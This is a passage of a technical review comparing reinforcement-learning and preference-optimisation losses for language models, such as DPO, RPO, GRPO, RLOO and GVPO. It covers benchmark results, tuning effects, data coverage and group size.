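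In the 2025 experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.8% on the MATH500 benchmark and 20.7% on the 2024 AIME competition after training with GVPO, compared with 80.0% and 14.8% with GRPO. The gaps were smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested with ten random seeds, which scored 77.4% on MATH500 and 15.6% on AIME with GVPO, compared with 76.3% and 13.6% with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also mixed earlier responses into the smaller model's training batches, and MATH500 performance remained good at all the proportions they tried. This is direct evidence that old responses can be useful, though it covers one model and one benchmark.

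Another experiment shows how much the method depends on the complete squared loss. The expanded loss contains the variance of the policy's log-probabilities within the group and their covariance with the reference model's. Removing either term made the model write incoherent text and score zero on all five benchmarks. Without the variance term, the loss is linear in the log-probabilities, so it has no minimum and training can keep pushing them without limit. Without the covariance term, the loss behaves as if the reference model were uniform, so apart from the effect of the rewards, training pulls the policy towards making all strings of tokens equally likely.

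### How much the old data must cover

Language models give almost every string some probability, so they formally meet the coverage condition in the GVPO proof. But a response with a probability of $10^{-50}$ will never appear in a finite dataset. Cao and colleagues prove that, with finite data, the gap to the optimal policy shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, provided the data cover the responses favoured by *every* policy that training could produce. Without that coverage, training can move probability to responses that nobody scored, as it can with stored pairs.

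REBEL needs less coverage because by default at least one response in each pair comes from the current policy. Gao and colleagues show that if training fits the reward gaps well on the sampled pairs, the best policy it produces can compete with any policy that the other sampling distribution covers. New samples include responses the policy has started to write, even those that were rare in the original data.

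Cao and colleagues also analyse lowering the baseline by a constant $\delta$ as a remedy for purely old data. The weights then no longer sum to zero, and this adds $\delta$ times the gradient of an SFT loss on the recorded responses, which discourages the policy from moving probability away from them. The data then need to cover only the policy that training has to match, not every policy it could produce. NVIDIA's small SFT loss has a similar effect, but it raises the probability of preferred responses only, while a lower baseline raises that of every response in the data.

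## Does the choice of loss matter when all else is fixed?

RPO-bwd and RPO-sqloo have the same ideal policy, but training stops long before a language model reaches it, so the two losses can produce different models. A fair comparison needs the same starting model, the same data and similar tuning effort. Sun and colleagues built such a test for the RPO framework. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eight offline losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026).

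### A test with a known judge

Researchers usually train on one set of preferences and evaluate on a benchmark that reflects another, so a loss can fit its training labels well and still score poorly. Sun and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as a *ground-truth judge* in place of human raters. It both labels the training data and scores the finished models.

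The experiments started with the Llama-3 8B and 70B base models, each given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 responses written by Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. The SFT model then generated several responses to each of 120,000 other prompts from LMSYS-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the judge scored them. For the pairwise losses, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and a random response became the rejected one. A held-out set of 1,024 prompts was used to tune settings and choose checkpoints, and another 1,024 from the same source were used as a test. A second test used the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which come from a different distribution. The win rate is how often the judge scores the trained model's response above the SFT model's, so the SFT model has a win rate of 50%.

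They chose this metric because MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to multi-turn questions, was too noisy. In a trial with the 8B model, they compared training on LMSYS prompts with training on synthetic ones. The judge's scores rose steadily in both cases, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they were almost uninformative. Training on LMSYS prompts gave the higher win rate on the LMSYS test, 70.5% to 67.3%, but training on synthetic prompts came out slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, 73.3% to 71.6%. The results therefore still depend on the test prompts, even with a less noisy metric.

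The test treats the judge's scores as correct, so a model that exploits the judge's mistakes gets full credit. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge's training data, which consists of 10,681 prompts with two responses each, rated by US annotators on five attributes. The dataset excludes non-English prompts and prompts with code because the annotators lacked the expertise to rate them, so the judge's scores on such prompts are extrapolations. The starting models also imitate Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, which NVIDIA had aligned with the help of the same reward model, so they already tend towards responses the judge scores highly. Nobody has repeated the test with a different judge.

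Sun and colleagues also do not control for length. The judge is partly protected against length bias, because it learns verbosity as a separate attribute and the correlation between length and helpfulness in its training data is only 0.08. But two losses can reach the same score with answers of different lengths. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained models with ArmoRM, a reward model designed to counteract length bias. DPO and SimPO, which received the scores only as preferences, still produced policies whose implicit rewards rose with length. REBEL, which uses a squared loss to fit the actual reward gaps, showed this trend much less. If the same happened with the Nemotron judge, a reward-aware loss could have an advantage over DPO that average scores and win rates would not reveal.

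Each loss was run only once at 70B. With 1,024 prompts and win rates near 80%, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.5 points from the choice of prompts alone, or somewhat less because both models answer the same prompts. Variation between training runs adds to this. Sun and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they list tuning ranges for both RPO losses and for the online methods, but none for DPO or SimPO.

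### Keeping the size of the gap did not help

The table gives the offline win rates with two responses per prompt. The 8B figures are averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Loss | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| RPO-bwd | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
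| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| RPO-sqloo | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

DPO, SimPO and RPO-bwd lead at both sizes, though their order changes from column to column. KTO and RPO-sqloo trail all three in every column by 3 to 14 points. Offline runs with four responses per prompt gave similar results.

The comparison between DPO and RPO-bwd is the most relevant to the case for reward-aware training. RPO-bwd received the exact scores that the evaluation would later use, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. That advantage and any bias the researchers had towards their own method should both have favoured RPO-bwd. Yet DPO did as well at 8B and slightly better at 70B, though the difference at 70B could be due to chance.

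NVIDIA had moved from DPO to RPO because DPO overfitted in long training and unlearned good answers. The test made both problems unlikely. Training lasted one epoch of about 470 steps, with a checkpoint every 50, and Sun and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best, so they would have discarded a model that had begun to overfit. Pairing the best response with a random one should also produce fewer near ties than pairing two random responses, and the two losses differ most on near ties. A large η, which the tuning range allowed, would also make RPO-bwd behave much like DPO. RPO-bwd could therefore still outperform DPO in longer training or on closely matched pairs, but Sun and colleagues did not demonstrate this.

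The experiments do not include training with IPO, although the framework covers it. They do include distilled DPO, because RPO-sqloo with two responses and η = 1 is exactly that loss.

### Online RPO-bwd against RLOO

The two RPO losses also differed in online training, where RPO-sqloo is RLOO. With four fresh responses per prompt and the judge's scores as the reward, the win rates were:

| Model | Test | RPO-bwd | RLOO |
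|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | LMSYS | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 0.5 |
| 8B | AlpacaEval | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 74.8 ± 1.1 |
| 70B | LMSYS | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| 70B | AlpacaEval | 85.5 | 76.1 |

In the runs that Sun and colleagues plotted, RPO-bwd's reward rose faster while its KL divergence from the reference model grew more slowly. They conclude that RPO-bwd optimises the KL-regularised objective better, since a policy with higher reward and smaller divergence does better on that objective at any penalty strength. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through, while every RPO-bwd run remained stable.

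A plausible reason is that RPO-bwd's softmax limits the influence of extreme rewards. In RLOO, a single extreme score can cause a large update.

The size of the advantage at 70B is harder to interpret because the learning rate was not tuned. Sun and colleagues fixed it at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B models. For the 8B models they tried rates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the gap on the LMSYS test shrank to 0.7 points. A lower learning rate is a common remedy for unstable training, so it might have stabilised some of the 70B RLOO runs.

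The two methods also had different effective penalties (β/η) at 70B, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.001 for RPO-bwd and from 0.001 to 0.03 for RLOO. At 8B, the range for β extended down to 0.0001. The 70B runs lasted no more than 250 steps, or 13% of an epoch, so the comparison covers early progress. RPO-bwd was clearly easier to train under these conditions, but a well-tuned RLOO might narrow the 7-point gap.

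### Eight losses with similar tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight offline losses that learn from preference labels alone. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are *pairwise*, meaning they depend on the difference between the scores of two responses. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are *pointwise*, meaning they also push each response's own score up or down. The losses also differ in how they score a response. ORPO and ASFT use its odds, π/(1 − π), while most of the others compare the policy with a reference model.

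ORPO and ASFT normally combine preference training with SFT in a single stage and have no β. To compare all eight losses under the same conditions, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate first stage and added a β to both. Separating the stages alone raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate with ORPO from 14.8% to 24.1%. They then tried at least six values of β for every loss, usually with three or four learning rates, which took about 651 GPU-days in total.

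The table shows the best result for each loss. The first column is the win rate for summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4o. The next two are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The last is average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The 3B and 8B models are versions of Llama 3, and the 14B model is Qwen 2.5.

| Loss | Type | 3B, summaries | 3B, chat | 8B, chat | 14B, mathematics |
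|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

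On chat with the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, by 5.1 points on average. The pairwise losses were within 1.4 points of each other, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.8. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on chat with Mistral 7B. The two groups scored about the same on summarisation, which was easy enough for nearly every loss to exceed 90%, and on chat with the 3B model, for which the task was hard.

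A permutation test gives the 8B difference a p-value of 0.014. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, the actual split produced the largest difference, so p is 1/70, the lowest value this test can give. All four chat metrics at 8B had this p-value, including MT-Bench with a newer judge model. At 3B, two of the four had it, and the other two had p-values of 0.057 and 0.44.

These eight losses also differ in other ways, so comparing the groups does not isolate the effect of using a pairwise or pointwise loss. A better control uses the same scoring formula in both. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with the score from AlphaPO, another preference method. At 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on mathematics and the pointwise version 29.2%. A score based on the forward KL divergence gave 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively. At 7B, the gap was at most 0.3 points for both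 scores.

KTO also evaluates each response separately, so its weak results with the ground-truth judge fit this pattern. RPO-sqloo's weak results with that judge don't fit it, because RPO-sqloo depends only on reward gaps.

### Why pointwise losses might fall behind

The explanation that Gorbatovski and colleagues propose concerns the average score of all responses to a prompt. Only a pointwise loss gives the model a reason to adjust this average because, like KTO, it depends on the level of each score. With ASFT, for instance, the loss for a pair with scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ is

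$$-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l).$$

If the scores are 3 and 1, the order is already right, but raising both by a small amount ε increases the loss by about 0.68ε, so training pushes both scores down. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this takes up capacity the model could use for pairs it still ranks wrongly. A weak model on a hard task has little capacity for either, and a strong model on an easy task has enough for both, so the difference should be largest between these extremes.

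One test of the idea used a small neural network that learned to rank pairs of numbers. When average scores did not differ between prompts, all the losses reached the same accuracy. When the scores for half of the prompts were raised, pairwise losses did better in a network with three hidden units, but the results overlapped with one unit and converged with more than four. The pointwise losses removed more of the difference between prompts, as the theory predicts. In the 8B models, too, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training, but the evidence from the 3B models was mixed.

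The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism explains the chat results, because Gorbatovski and colleagues have no independent measure of task difficulty and classify tasks as easy or hard partly by the models' scores.

Matrenok and colleagues provide a useful counterexample. Their method, QRPO, is pointwise, yet it matched or beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their chat settings. QRPO replaces a response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For a continuous reward these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the partition function is the same for every prompt and has an exact formula:

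$$Z=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

At β = 0.1, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so the optimal policy raises the probability of responses in roughly the top 23% and lowers the rest. QRPO gives every response a target level consistent with the KL-regularised objective, whereas ASFT applies the same push to every preferred response, even if all the responses to a prompt are poor. The weakness may therefore come from using the wrong target levels rather than from using target levels at all. QRPO also uses reward scores, which the pointwise losses in the other study did not, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

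Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to fixed datasets with binary labels. Their study does not cover online training or any loss that uses the size of a reward gap.

### Tuning can reorder the losses

Small differences between losses are hard to trust when a change of settings can produce larger ones. For example, Meng and colleagues reported 11.8% for IPO on AlpacaEval 2. In a similar set-up, also with Mistral 7B and the same kind of data, Gorbatovski and colleagues reached 24.5% with IPO, their best length-controlled result for that model.

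*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B and five runs of each method. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. The test could have missed moderate gains, since ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher than DPO's and the difference was still not significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. But with the 7B model, SimPO was the best method at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and IPO at 81.4%.

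Li attributes SimPO's reversal to model size, but all the losses used β = 0.1, which suits some of them much better than others. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO did best at β = 0.1 and SimPO at β = 20. With Li's settings of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the average log-probability per token has to differ by 5 between the two responses to reach SimPO's margin. Few pairs will differ that much, so the loss keeps pushing the responses apart even when the model already ranks them correctly. The 1.5B result is therefore better evidence against that setting than against SimPO.

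GSM8K scores can also depend heavily on format. The untrained 3B model in Li's study gave the right answer 62.9% of the time, but only 10.7% of its answers were both right and in the required format. At 1.5B, the five main methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH benchmark.

Even with tuning, SimPO does better than DPO in some comparisons and worse in others. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), an 8B model trained with SimPO averaged about 1 point lower across 11 benchmarks than one trained with DPO on the same data and from the same starting model. Matrenok and colleagues gave DPO, SimPO, REBEL and QRPO the same tuning budget of 225 trained models each. SimPO was ahead of DPO in three of the four chat settings and level in the other, but its solutions to programming problems passed 22.3% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for DPO. A developer choosing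 between them would learn more from testing both on the intended task than from a general ranking.

### Why did the squared loss do badly?

IPO and RPO-sqloo use the same squared distance, but IPO is among the best losses in one study and RPO-sqloo is among the worst in the other.

Length normalisation does not explain this. Gorbatovski and colleagues applied it to SimPO, ORPO and ASFT but not to IPO, and RPO-sqloo also uses the total log-probability of a response. Their best β for IPO on chat, 0.001, confirms that IPO used totals, because it sets a target of 500 for the difference in log-ratios. That is possible for a total over several hundred tokens but far too large for an average per token. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 does not explain it either, since without the correction IPO still won 24.4% of comparisons at 8B, well ahead of NCA and Cal-DPO at about 19%.

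The shape of the loss is another possible explanation. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that a squared loss keeps the policy closer to the reference model than a logistic loss such as DPO's. But IPO also uses a squared loss, so the shape cannot be the whole explanation.

IPO and RPO-sqloo differ in their targets. IPO's is constant, while RPO-sqloo's follows the reward gap and so gives outliers more influence. The published results allow a rough estimate of a typical gap. DPO raised the 8B model's average score by 0.22 and won 70.5% of comparisons, so if score differences are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.4. A pair with a gap of 2 would then start training with five times the gradient and 25 times the loss of a pair with a gap of 0.4. If many of the largest gaps come from responses that failed outright, training may teach the model to avoid rare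 failures more than to improve its ordinary answers.

RPO-bwd limits the influence of such pairs. On the same pairs and scores, it beat RPO-sqloo by 5.8 points at 8B and 6.6 at 70B on the LMSYS test, as this hypothesis predicts. The REBEL results of Matrenok and colleagues count against it. REBEL also fits a squared loss to real reward gaps, and its length-controlled reward was within 0.002 of DPO's in all four chat settings, where training raised the reward by about 0.01 to 0.04. On AlpacaEval 2, it was within 1.5 points of DPO in three settings and 7.3 points behind in the fourth. So squared losses on reward gaps are not always weak, though ArmoRM's scores may contain fewer extreme gaps than the Nemotron judge's.

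The tuning range suggests another explanation, that the policy's targets may have been too close to the reference model. For offline RPO-sqloo, Sun and colleagues tried β between 0.003 and 0.1, so η/β never exceeded about 333, compared with up to 100,000 for RPO-bwd. Even at β = 0.003, a typical gap of 0.4 gives a target of only 133 for the difference in log-ratios, about a quarter of the 500 that worked best for IPO. This explanation would also fit the online results, where RLOO nearly caught up at 8B once the range for β extended lower.

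Nobody has tested either hypothesis directly, but simple experiments could tell them apart. Capping the gaps should help RPO-sqloo if extreme gaps are the problem, and lowering β should help if the targets are too small. Training IPO on Sun and colleagues' pairs would also show whether the squared distance can do well under their judge when every pair has the same target.

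## Do more responses per prompt help?

A developer with a reward model can generate as many responses to each prompt as the budget allows. The developer can then choose a single training pair from the larger set of candidates, put more responses into each term of the loss (which raises $K$), or train on more responses in total. Experiments often mix these changes. Going from two to four responses on the same 1,000 prompts raises $K$ and doubles the total number of responses. Using four responses on 500 prompts keeps the total fixed but halves the number of prompts.

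### Choosing a pair from more candidates

Choosing each pair from more candidates makes the preference clearer without adding any pairs. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random responses then differ by 1.13 on average. The best of four candidates and a random one of the other three differ by 1.37 on average, and with eight candidates the gap is 1.63. Meng and colleagues kept the best and worst of five for SimPO, which would give an average gap of 2.33.

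Selection can also save time in online training. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) generates many responses to a prompt but trains on a subset chosen so that the rewards vary as much as possible. In six settings, this reached 99% of GRPO's peak performance 1.7 to 3 times as fast as GRPO did. The method makes the most sense when generating a response takes far fewer resources than training on it.

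### Two or four responses in an offline loss

In their offline experiments with a ground-truth judge, Sun and colleagues raised $K$ from 2 to 4 for both RPO losses, keeping the starting model and prompts the same. The table gives the win rates against the SFT model.

| Loss | Model | LMSYS, $K=2$ | LMSYS, $K=4$ | AlpacaEval, $K=2$ | AlpacaEval, $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO-bwd | 8B | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 72.3 ± 0.3 |
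| RPO-bwd | 70B | 78.7 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| RPO-sqloo | 8B | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 60.1 ± 0.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 63.8 ± 1.1 |
| RPO-sqloo | 70B | 72.1 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

With $K=4$, four of the eight win rates rose and four fell, and the average change was less than 0.1 points. The two largest changes were both for RPO-sqloo on LMSYS prompts, a 3.2-point fall at 8B and a 4-point rise at 70B. The fall is larger than would be expected by chance, given the confidence intervals, but the average reward hardly changed, from 5.448 to 5.445. The rise comes from one run of each version. Average rewards rose in six of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.03.

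These results suggest that going from two to four responses per prompt has no clear effect in offline training. They don't cover larger groups, which Sun and colleagues did not try, or online training, where every run they report used four responses.

The way Sun and colleagues built the pairs may also have hidden a benefit. Each pair contained the highest-scoring of several candidates, so the $K=2$ runs already benefited from extra samples. They do not state how many candidates they generated or how they chose the four responses for $K=4$. A large η could matter too, because the scores below the best one then have little effect on RPO-bwd.

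### Other losses for sets and rankings

Several other offline losses accept more than two responses. InfoNCA, from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turns the rewards into labels with a softmax and fits the policy's log-ratios to them. This is the same construction as RPO-bwd for $K$ responses.

A ranking loss uses only the order of the responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by assuming that a rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues give the matching version of DPO. With the responses sorted from best to worst and $a_k$ as the implicit reward of response $k$, the loss is

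$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{a_j}}.$$

With two responses this is ordinary DPO, and with more it still ignores how far apart the responses are in quality.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, propose a loss (GGPO) that works on the KL-penalised rewards $R_k$:

$$\beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{R_k/\beta}\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k.$$

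The GGPO loss, like the RPO loss, is zero only when all the penalised rewards in the group are equal. At the start of training, its gradient points in the same direction as the RPO-bwd gradient with η equal to GGPO's $1/\beta$. The directions differ once the policy moves away from the reference model.

Zhang and Zhang also give a theoretical reason to prefer larger groups. They prove a guarantee that compares one response from the trained policy with the best of several from the model that generated the data. Groups of four allow a comparison with the best of three, and groups of eight with the best of seven. If the model that generated the data solves a problem 20% of the time, the best of three is correct 49% of the time and the best of seven 79%. But the guarantee subtracts an error term that grows with the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same response. This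 ratio can be very large for long responses, so the result does not establish that larger groups work better in practice.

### What a larger group adds

Adding responses to a prompt adds pairs faster than it adds information. $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but only $K-1$ of their reward gaps are independent. For example, if A scores 1 point more than B and B scores 2 points more than C, A must score 3 points more than C. RPO-sqloo sums the loss over all pairs, so going from two to four responses raises the number of terms from one to six, but the number of independent gaps only from one to three.

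In online training, a larger group also provides a more accurate baseline. If the rewards are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's leave-one-out baseline has variance $\sigma^2/(K-1)$, and each response's advantage has variance

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K-1}=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\sigma^2.$$

This is $2\sigma^2$ for two responses, $1.33\sigma^2$ for four, $1.14\sigma^2$ for eight and $1.03\sigma^2$ for 32. A perfect baseline would still leave $\sigma^2$, so going from two responses to four removes two thirds of the noise that a better baseline could remove, and going beyond eight gains little.

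If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer prompts per batch, which adds noise because different prompts call for different updates. Let $w$ be the variance that a single response contributes with a perfect baseline, and $v$ the variance of the true gradient between prompts. If rewards are roughly independent of the gradients they multiply, a batch of $N$ responses has a total variance of about

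$$\frac1N\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\,w+K\,v\right),$$

which is smallest at $K=1+\sqrt{w/v}$. A group of four is best when $w$ is nine times $v$, and a group of 16 when it is 225 times $v$.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured this trade-off for GRPO by comparing the gradient from a batch with a more accurate one from a larger set of responses. It kept the batch size fixed and varied the group size. With 4,096 responses per batch, groups of 16 gave a cosine similarity between the two gradients within 0.015 of the best in every setting, including mathematics questions and two simulated control tasks. This measures the accuracy of individual updates, and more accurate updates may not lead directly to better final models.

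### Right-or-wrong rewards

A reward model with graded scores will almost never give two different responses exactly the same score, so even a pair has a reward gap to learn from. A program that checks answers usually gives only 1 or 0. A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong then carries no reward signal, and Bay and Yearick call it silent. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is $p^K+(1-p)^K$:

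| Success rate | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 91% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |

Bay and Yearick's estimate of 44% silent groups on Big-Math is for groups of eight. It rises to 59% for groups of four and falls to 17% for groups of 64. They say that 11.2% of the problems would be silent at any group size because the model that supplied the solve rates got them right in none or all of its 64 attempts. That figure is probably too high, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has about a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, and a larger group would sometimes contain a correct answer.

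Small groups waste less than the table suggests. If a model solves a set of problems 5% of the time, about 3.2 of every 64 responses will be correct, however they are grouped. In pairs, a correct response is wasted only if its partner is also correct, so about 3.0 of the 3.2 still contribute to training. Most of the discarded responses are wrong answers paired with other wrong answers. For a fixed number of prompts, larger groups produce more correct answers because they contain more responses in total.

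*Prism-GRPO* (2026) provides evidence that silent groups, in which every attempt has the same outcome, hurt training. The method trains robot policies and adds a quality score to distinguish attempts with the same outcome. With 512 attempts per update, it improved on ordinary GRPO most in groups of eight, less in groups of 16, and hardly at all in groups of 32. Larger groups more often contained both successes and failures, so there was less missing signal for the quality score to recover. A graded reward can therefore provide some of the benefit of a larger group.

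### Why GRPO favours larger groups on hard problems

Bay and Yearick derive a rule for how many responses a problem needs. They compare GRPO's average update at a given group size with its update in the limit of very large groups. To come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that limit, the group size must be at least about

$$\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

The approximation is too low for small groups and extreme success rates, so they also calculate exact values. Reaching 95% of the limit takes 11 responses at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10%, and 69 at 5%. A group of eight responses reaches 93% of the limit at a success rate of 50%, but only 54% at 5%.

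This rule holds only when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. If only one response in a group of $K$ is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 1 in a pair, 2.6 in a group of eight and 5.6 in a group of 32. Larger groups therefore put more emphasis on rare successes. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and its average update is the same for every $K\ge2$. For RLOO and online RPO-sqloo, a larger group reduces noise but does not correct a systematic error.

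A smaller average update does not necessarily mean worse training, either. By Bay and Yearick's measure, a pair produces at most 50% of the large-group update, even on a problem of medium difficulty. But part of the shortfall is a difference in step size, which the learning rate or Adam can offset. The rest changes how much weight each problem gets. Bay and Yearick tested their formulas on 6,000 simulated prompts, each with one adjustable parameter, so their experiments do not show how group size affects a language model's accuracy.

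### Results from online training

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO works mainly by contrasting correct and incorrect responses, as DPO does, and that two responses per prompt are enough for this contrast. The two responses come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients are correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the shared noise. If the correlation is 0.7, the best weighting of the subtracted gradient cuts the variance roughly in half.

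In their experiments, GRPO with pairs kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with groups of 16, using one eighth as many responses and 21% of the training time. But group size changes the objective as well as the amount of noise. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gives a pair with one right and one wrong response advantages of +1 and −1, as RLOO does. Training with pairs therefore maximises the ordinary success rate, while training with large groups optimises GRPO's altered objective.

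Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found more benefit from large groups of responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt. For a given number of unique prompts, groups of 32 gave the lowest error rate, though they used eight times as many responses as groups of four. At equal compute, small groups did better when total compute was low, and large groups did better when it was high. The two studies are compatible if training on pairs is efficient at first and larger groups become worthwhile as training continues.

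The result also depends on the measure of success. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and reported both pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. The table shows both metrics averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
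| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@1 rose steadily with group size, but by only 3 points in total from groups of 2 to groups of 32. Pass@256 fell by 10.9 points from groups of 2 to groups of 8, ending below the untrained model, and then partly recovered. On benchmarks outside mathematics, pass@1 showed no clear trend, while pass@256 was again lowest at intermediate group sizes.

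Plyusov and colleagues' explanation is that an update can reinforce common solutions while missing rare ones. Suppose 45% of a model's responses solve a problem by common methods, 5% solve it by a rare method and 50% fail. The chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses but no example of the rare method is 45% for two responses, 71% for four, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. In small groups, the responses are often all correct or all incorrect, which leaves the policy unchanged, while large groups usually include the rare method. Groups of intermediate size are the most likely to shift probability away from it.

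The size of the updates probably matters too. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate for groups of eight, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, recovering nearly half of the loss relative to pairs. Pass@1 also rose slightly, to 37.8%. Their other remedy reduces the weight of problems the model already solves often. With groups of eight, this gave a pass@1 of 38.6% and a pass@256 of 70.3%, close to the results for ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of larger groups without generating more responses.

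Other studies found small effects over narrower ranges. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO's final accuracy on programming problems was 15.6% with 8 responses per prompt, 15.3% with 12 and 15.4% with 16. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, reports only modest gains from increasing attempts per task from four to eight.

### Spending more on hard problems

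A single group size is a compromise, because problems differ in difficulty and the model improves during training. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of groups of eight, where a hard question may get no correct responses while an easy one gets more responses than it needs. It therefore proposes varying the number of responses between questions.

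DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead discards silent groups and generates replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it improved performance on the hardest quarter of the problems faster than ordinary GRPO did, but it generated 3.5 times as many responses. Most of the extra responses went to problems that the model almost always solved or almost always failed. Replacing silent groups therefore makes the most sense when generating responses takes little compute, or when the developer can first remove problems that are far too easy or too hard.

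## When does an explicit reward model help?

Every extra response a developer generates needs a score before it can be used in a reward-aware loss. The score may come from a large judge such as NVIDIA's, a program that checks answers, or a reward model the developer trains on existing preference data. These sources vary greatly in quality, and whether any of them improves on plain preference labels depends partly on what "explicit" means.

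### What "implicit" and "explicit" refer to

The RPO loss always compares an implicit reward with a target. Implicit and explicit methods differ partly in this target, which can be a label alone, as in DPO, or a difference between scores, as in RPO-bwd.

Another contrast is whether a separate model exists that can score new responses. Sun and colleagues mean this when they give DPO and RLHF as examples of implicit and explicit reward models. The two contrasts are independent. A developer may have scores for a stored dataset but no access to the model that produced them. A developer may also use a reward model to pick the better response in each pair, then discard the scores and train with DPO.

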